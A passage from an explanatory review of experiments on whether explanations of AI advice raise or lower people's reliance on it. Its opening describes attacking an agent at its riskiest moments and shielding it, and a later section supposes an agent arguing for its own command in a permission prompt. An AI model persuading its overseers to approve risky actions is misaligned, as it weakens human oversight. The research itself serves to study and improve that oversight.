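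Explanations may be more useful to developers looking for weaknesses. Shefin and colleagues used the graph to find the riskiest situations and attacked the agent there. Attacking at half of the opportunities reduced the agent's safety by about 72 per cent. They then added protection that replaced an action whenever its estimated risk was too high, and the best version left the attacks with little effect. This protection uses the risk estimates directly, so it can work even if nobody reads or trusts the explanation.

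## Experiments on whether explanations raise or lower reliance on AI advice

Experiments on AI advice measure whether an explanation changes what people do, which the studies of explained shields mostly did not. Participants answer questions with help from an AI system that is sometimes wrong, and researchers record which advice they follow. In some experiments, explanations helped people reject wrong advice. In others, explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, or made little difference.

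### How the standard experiment works

A typical experiment has three steps:

1. The participant answers a question alone, such as which disease a patient has.
2. The AI's answer appears. Chance decides whether the participant also sees an explanation.
3. The participant keeps the first answer or changes it.

Raees and Papangelis describe two measures for this design, which Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Both count only disagreements, because a participant who agreed with the AI from the start reveals nothing about its influence. Of the cases in which the user starts with a wrong answer and the AI is right, *relative AI reliance* is the share in which the user switches to the AI's answer. Of the cases in which the user starts with the right answer and the AI is wrong, *relative self-reliance* is the share in which the user doesn't switch.

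An invented example shows why researchers need both. Suppose users initially disagree with an AI on 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and the AI is right on 75 of them:

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation that exposes errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches when the AI is right (75 questions) | 45 | 60 | 60 |
| Switches when the AI is wrong (25 questions) | 15 | 20 | 5 |
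| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Right final answers | 55 | 65 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation adds ten right answers, but it does not make users better at telling right advice from wrong. They switch to the AI's answer 80 per cent of the time whether it is right or wrong, and would get 75 answers right if they always switched. Only the explanation that exposes errors helps them get more answers right than the AI.

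More generally, suppose an explanation makes users switch more often by the same amount, $\delta$, whether the AI is right or wrong. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of the disagreements, the share of right answers changes by

$$a\delta - (1-a)\delta = (2a-1)\,\delta$$

If $a$ is 75 per cent and $\delta$ is 20 percentage points, users gain 10 points. If the AI were right in only 40 per cent of the disagreements, users would lose 4 points with the same explanation. An explanation that only persuades users can therefore look useful in an experiment with an accurate AI.

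The standard design may also understate overreliance because it asks people to decide before they see the advice, which is a recognised way to make them think harder about it. Most software doesn't ask for a decision first. A doctor whose screen shows the AI's diagnosis from the start may never form an independent opinion.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

In early studies, people made better decisions with explained AI advice than alone, which seemed to show that explanations worked. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared eight such studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that the AI alone would have done better still. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51 per cent accuracy alone and 75 per cent with the AI, while the AI alone reached 87 per cent. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would therefore have improved their scores.

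Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Many failed the screening, especially for the logic questions, which left about 100 people in each group. All the groups with AI help saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for a logic answer. Participants answered each question once, after seeing the advice.

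People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. For beer reviews, accuracy was 89 per cent with the AI's confidence figure alone and 88 per cent with an explanation of its answer. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Explanations written by a person did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews either, so poor computer-generated explanations were probably not the main problem.

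Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did 5 per cent better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were easy to spot. Participants learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have noticed the mistakes and become more sceptical.

A newer experiment used advice from a language model, GPT-5.1, and again found that people agreed with the advice more but were no better at detecting its errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. Every participant saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both. The AI was right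 about 75 per cent of the cars.

| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate verdicts, all explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

Adding explanations raised the share of right decisions by 2.1 percentage points for participants with only the overall verdict and by 3.8 points for those with separate verdicts. Mishra and colleagues count every right decision as appropriate reliance, so by their measure explanations helped. But the gain came from participants following right advice more often. Explanations did not help them reject wrong advice. Across the two comparisons, the rate at which they rejected it fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, which could be due to chance.

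All four groups would have made more correct decisions if they had always followed the AI. When participants went against it, they were wrong about two-thirds of the time. They may have had little reason to look closely, since they were paid a fixed amount regardless of how well they judged the cars. Participants also didn't make a first decision before seeing the AI's advice, so there is no way to tell which of them it persuaded and which would have agreed with it anyway.

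The separate verdicts gave people more information about how the AI had reached its conclusion but made them worse at catching its errors. When the verdicts on the photographs and the technical details agreed, showing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 71 to 80 per cent but cut rejection of wrong advice from 38 to 25 per cent. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not predict whether the AI was right. Both verdicts came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice. Participants could not have known that agreement was uninformative in this test, and in many real systems it might be a useful sign. Still, designers who display agreement without checking how well it predicts accuracy may do little more than make the advice more persuasive.

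Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the advice did not improve it further. Raees and Papangelis found in their review that explanations showing similar examples or the most influential features had no clear effect on appropriate reliance, while explanations designed to make people reason for themselves sometimes helped.

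### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that earlier experiments had mostly tested explanations that took about as much effort to check as the task took to do. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's answer, or accept it without thinking. An explanation should reduce overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

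In five studies, a total of 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time. Its explanation highlighted a path through the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. People could therefore find the mistake by following the path, without solving the maze.

The studies varied the effort and the reward:

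- *Difficulty of the task.* Explanations made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but reduced overreliance in large ones, which were 50 squares wide and 50 high. They also made people more accurate in the large mazes.
- *Difficulty of the explanation.* Written directions such as "left, left, up" took more effort to check than a highlighted path. People who received them accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation.
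- *Visibility of the error.* When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer.
- *Reward for accuracy.* People overrelied less when each solved maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

In the last study, people also put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to check or helped with harder mazes.

This account resembles the sum that users make about a safety mechanism. Let $t$ be the share of advice the user believes is right, $s$ the chance that a check would reveal a mistake, $h$ the loss from following wrong advice, and $c$ the cost of checking. Checking is then worthwhile when

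$$(1-t) \times s \times h > c$$

If the user knows that a fifth of the advice is wrong and that checking always leads to the right answer, a 50-cent reward for a correct answer makes checking worth 10 cents. At the studies' usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, that covers 30 seconds of checking. A one-cent reward covers only 0.6 seconds, so accepting the advice without checking it may be lazy, but it is also sensible.

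The more users trust advice, the less reason they have to check it, whereas trusting an alarm gives them more reason to stop and look when it sounds. An explanation can encourage checking by lowering $c$ or raising $s$, but it can also discourage checking by raising $t$. Vasconcelos and colleagues tried to keep trust from affecting their experiments, for example by withholding feedback in the main task, so their results mainly concern the effort of checking.

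The account fits the review experiment by Bansal and colleagues fairly well. Judging a review was easy and took people about 17 seconds. The explanation saved little of that effort because it highlighted only the words that had influenced the AI, and participants still had to read the rest to find out whether the AI had missed something, such as a harsh final sentence.

The logic questions are a better test because they were hard. People took about a minute on each and got roughly two-thirds right. Explanations still did not help them catch errors, so difficulty alone is not enough to make explanations help. Each explanation argued for the AI's answer, and judging the argument took much of the same reasoning as answering the question. A bad argument can also look much like a good one, whereas an error in the maze was visible as a line through a wall.

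Some people accepted *more* wrong answers when they had an explanation, which is hard to attribute to the effort of checking. If effort were the only factor, an explanation that didn't make checking easier should have left their behaviour unchanged. A likely reason is that a fluent argument raised people's trust in that particular answer. The written maze directions had no such effect, perhaps because a list of turns doesn't sound persuasive.

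People also fail to check when checking is easy and the stakes are high. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) cites the lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented. Looking up one of the citations would have revealed the problem. This is consistent with the inequality if the lawyers believed the model would never invent a case, making $1-t$ close to zero, but that is a guess made after the fact. The maze studies are stronger evidence because the researchers deliberately varied effort and reward.

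The mazes were also unusually favourable to explanations because every error was visible. An explanation from a real AI system may not reflect how the system reached its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes *plausibility*, whether an explanation makes sense to people, from *faithfulness*, how closely it matches the model's actual computation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may give users unjustified confidence. Even a faithful one may not help much if users cannot check it against the facts.

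### Making people think before they accept advice

If people accept wrong advice because that is the easiest option, designers can make accepting it harder. *Cognitive forcing* adds a step that encourages people to think, such as answering first or waiting before they see an explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), as summarised by Vasconcelos and colleagues, found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance. However, people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

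This casts some doubt on the claim that trust leads to protection. A company that chose between designs by surveying users would probably reject the one that worked best. Cognitive forcing also reduces performance, so users might switch it off if they could, and the experiment was too short to show whether they would become annoyed with it over months.

Cognitive forcing also made people less likely to follow correct advice. To that extent, it has the opposite effect to a persuasive explanation, making people follow the AI less often without helping them tell when it is wrong. By the formula for uniform changes in agreement, this helps only if the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where it and the person disagree. Raees and Papangelis nevertheless list cognitive forcing among the methods that improved appropriate reliance, so people who stop to think probably also get somewhat better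 at recognising errors.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

One way to reduce the drawbacks of such steps is to use them only when a user seems too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with the standard design. People with a university degree answered school science questions, and doctors chose between four diagnoses for invented patients. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI, learned the right answer after each one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

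Doctors' trust after one case predicted how they would treat the AI's advice on the next:

| When the doctor first disagreed with the AI | High trust | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong diagnosis | 26% | 8% |

| When the doctor first disagreed with the AI | Low trust | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right diagnosis | 68% | 40% |

These trust ratings are clearer evidence that trust matters than a single questionnaire at the end of an experiment, because each rating came before the decision it predicted. The AI was equally reliable throughout, so a doctor whose trust had fallen after a few bad cases was reacting partly to luck. But the researchers did not assign trust levels at random, so some differences between trusting and distrustful moments may come from differences between doctors.

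Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI give reasons for its answer when trust was very low, and a *counter-explanation*, meaning reasons why its answer might be wrong, when trust was very high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent and improved decision accuracy by up to 20 per cent. Forced pauses at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance, but pauses at moments of low trust, which gave users more time to think but no new reason to believe the AI, did not reduce underreliance.

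These explanations could help even if they only persuaded. A distrustful doctor rejects most of the right diagnoses, so pushing that doctor towards the AI corrects more mistakes than it causes, provided the AI is usually right when they disagree. A trusting doctor can benefit from a push in the other direction. Bansal and colleagues had tried a related method that gave reasons for an alternative answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less with the uncertain advice, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate, so suspecting that the AI was wrong did not necessarily help them find the right answer.

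The experiments had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople in each group, and the largest effects among several comparisons tend to shrink when someone repeats the study. Srinivasan and Thomason did find similar benefits with a real language model. A bigger practical problem is that their method requires measuring the user's trust at each moment. Their estimates from people's behaviour were too inaccurate to identify moments of high and low trust. A product would have to keep asking users to rate their trust, which would interrupt their work and tempt them to click any number.

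An assistant that argues for or against its own answer depending on how much trust the user reports is also less transparent than it seems. If it lists doubts only because the user reported high trust, the user could reasonably conclude that this answer is weaker than the last.

### Showing people the evidence

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tried to separate explanations of why an AI chose an answer from evidence that lets people judge the answer for themselves. They gave 208 people a fact-checking task with eight claims each, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. An AI judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half of its verdicts were wrong.

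One group got an explanation of the verdict, another got an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got no real explanation. Everyone could click to open two documents that the AI had based its verdict on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
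| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the AI's verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. But people with an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents when checking the verdict, presumably because the explanation already summarised them. This did no measurable harm in this experiment, but skipping documents would be dangerous if the summary left out the one that contradicted the verdict.

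Participants said they had used the evidence in 68 per cent of decisions and the explanation in 52 per cent. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which only 10 to 28 per cent of people clicked on an AI's sources. The higher rate fits the cost-benefit account, because there were only two documents and they opened in the same window, so checking took little effort. The task also gave people few other things to do, and the researchers had redesigned it after early participants focused so much on the evidence that they ignored the AI.

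Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence helped people evaluate the AI regardless of the explanation. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped, or whether explanations cause more overreliance when people have nothing to check them against. Testing this would have required a fourth group without the evidence. Choosing to do more research is also not quite the same as rejecting the AI's verdict, since a careful fact-checker might do so even when inclined to agree.

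Participants who trusted the AI more used explanations somewhat more (a correlation of 0.26) and evidence less (−0.29). One participant wrote that they "didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These correlations are small and don't show which came first, since people who checked the evidence would have found errors that lowered their trust. The link between trust and following the AI is less certain. The paper reports a correlation of 0.43 over all participants but negative correlations within each of the three groups. Those figures are very hard to reconcile, because the groups were assigned at random and trusted and used the AI to a similar extent.

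Participants also relied on cues that did not indicate accuracy in this experiment. They used 63 per cent of high-certainty verdicts and 47 per cent of low-certainty ones, although the researchers had made both equally likely to be right. Some thought evidence was more credible if it contained statistics, even though they did not know who had published it.

### Nurses and misleading predictions

Wrong AI advice can worsen decisions more than good advice improves them. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested AI tools meant to help nurses recognise patients who were about to have an emergency. About 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage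 risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data in the patient's record, or with both the prediction and the notes. The notes served as an explanation because they pointed to information a nurse could examine.

The three researchers measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account of the experiment, reports that participants did 53 to 67 per cent better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading.

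A loss of more than 100 per cent means that participants were, on average, more worried about the safe patients than about the emergencies. For example, participants might give emergencies an average rating of 7 and other cases 3 without AI, a gap of 4 points. With a loss of 120 per cent, they would rate the other cases 0.8 points higher than the emergencies. Participants handled these cases easily on their own, so the advice had overridden what they already knew.

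Adding the notes to a prediction did not significantly change the result. Notes alone had a similar but weaker effect, helping when the AI was right and misleading when it was wrong. The notes came from the same AI as the prediction, so they could draw attention to the data that supported its mistake rather than the data it ignored, which a nurse needs to see to find a missed warning sign.

Follow-up analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognise which predictions were wrong, and that this was not due to laziness. This challenges the cost-benefit account, in which people choose whether to make the effort. The nurses may have examined every patient carefully but interpreted the same heart rate differently after reading that the risk was low. If so, paying them more for accuracy, as in the maze study, would help less than showing them the prediction only after they had formed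 their own view.

The large losses come from the most misleading predictions, so they don't show what would happen on an average shift. An AI that is rarely badly wrong could still help more patients than it harms. But a hospital that looked only at the average could not see that its nurses were failing on cases they used to find easy.

### Expertise

Most of this research provides little evidence about experts because the participants were mostly novices. Even the nurse experiment included too few licensed nurses to compare them reliably with students.

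There is some evidence that people who know a subject are better at spotting errors in AI advice about it. In the used-car study, people who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice, even though the researchers had excluded professional dealers. According to Raees and Papangelis, people without expertise tend to rely more on AI as a task becomes more complex. Checking the advice takes them a lot of effort and is often inconclusive, because they may not recognise a mistake when they see it.

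Expertise does not fully protect people from bad AI advice. The doctors accepted a quarter of wrong diagnoses at moments of high trust. According to AI Frontiers, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes. Explanations may be more useful to people with less expertise, since experts may already know what the explanation says. Mishra and colleagues cite studies of medical imaging in which more detailed AI output mainly helped less experienced people.

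All these experiments used questions with known answers. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people also ask language models for career or relationship advice, where nobody can say afterwards which answers were right. Measures of appropriate reliance do not work for such questions, and explanations cannot reveal a clear error in the answer.

### From advice to mechanisms that block or correct

These results apply best to safety measures that leave the decision to a person. A permission prompt is like advice because the developer can accept or reject the command. The most effective prompts in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues made errors easier to find, but a prompt in which the agent argued for its own command could make a dangerous request more convincing.

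A warning differs from ordinary advice because the two possible mistakes can have very unequal consequences. In most experiments, following wrong advice and rejecting right advice each result in one wrong answer. In a cockpit, ignoring a true terrain warning can kill everyone on board, while heeding a false one wastes a few seconds. An explanation that makes pilots heed true and false warnings more often by the same amount might therefore save lives, even if most of the warnings are false. A similar explanation could do harm with hospital alerts, because heeding a false one can stop a patient from getting a drug they need.

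The experiments are much less useful to designers of automatic corrections. A driver has no time to read why a filter is braking, and an unconscious pilot cannot read an explanation, so it can only affect what the user does later, such as whether they leave the filter on. To measure that, researchers would have to let people switch the system off and follow them for weeks. The advice experiments and the study of explained chatbot refusals did neither.

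Explanations also take time, as the longer permission prompts did, and the short advice experiments barely captured this drawback. Vasconcelos and colleagues' result suggests explaining only those interventions that are hard to judge without help, and making the explanations quick to check against something the user can see.
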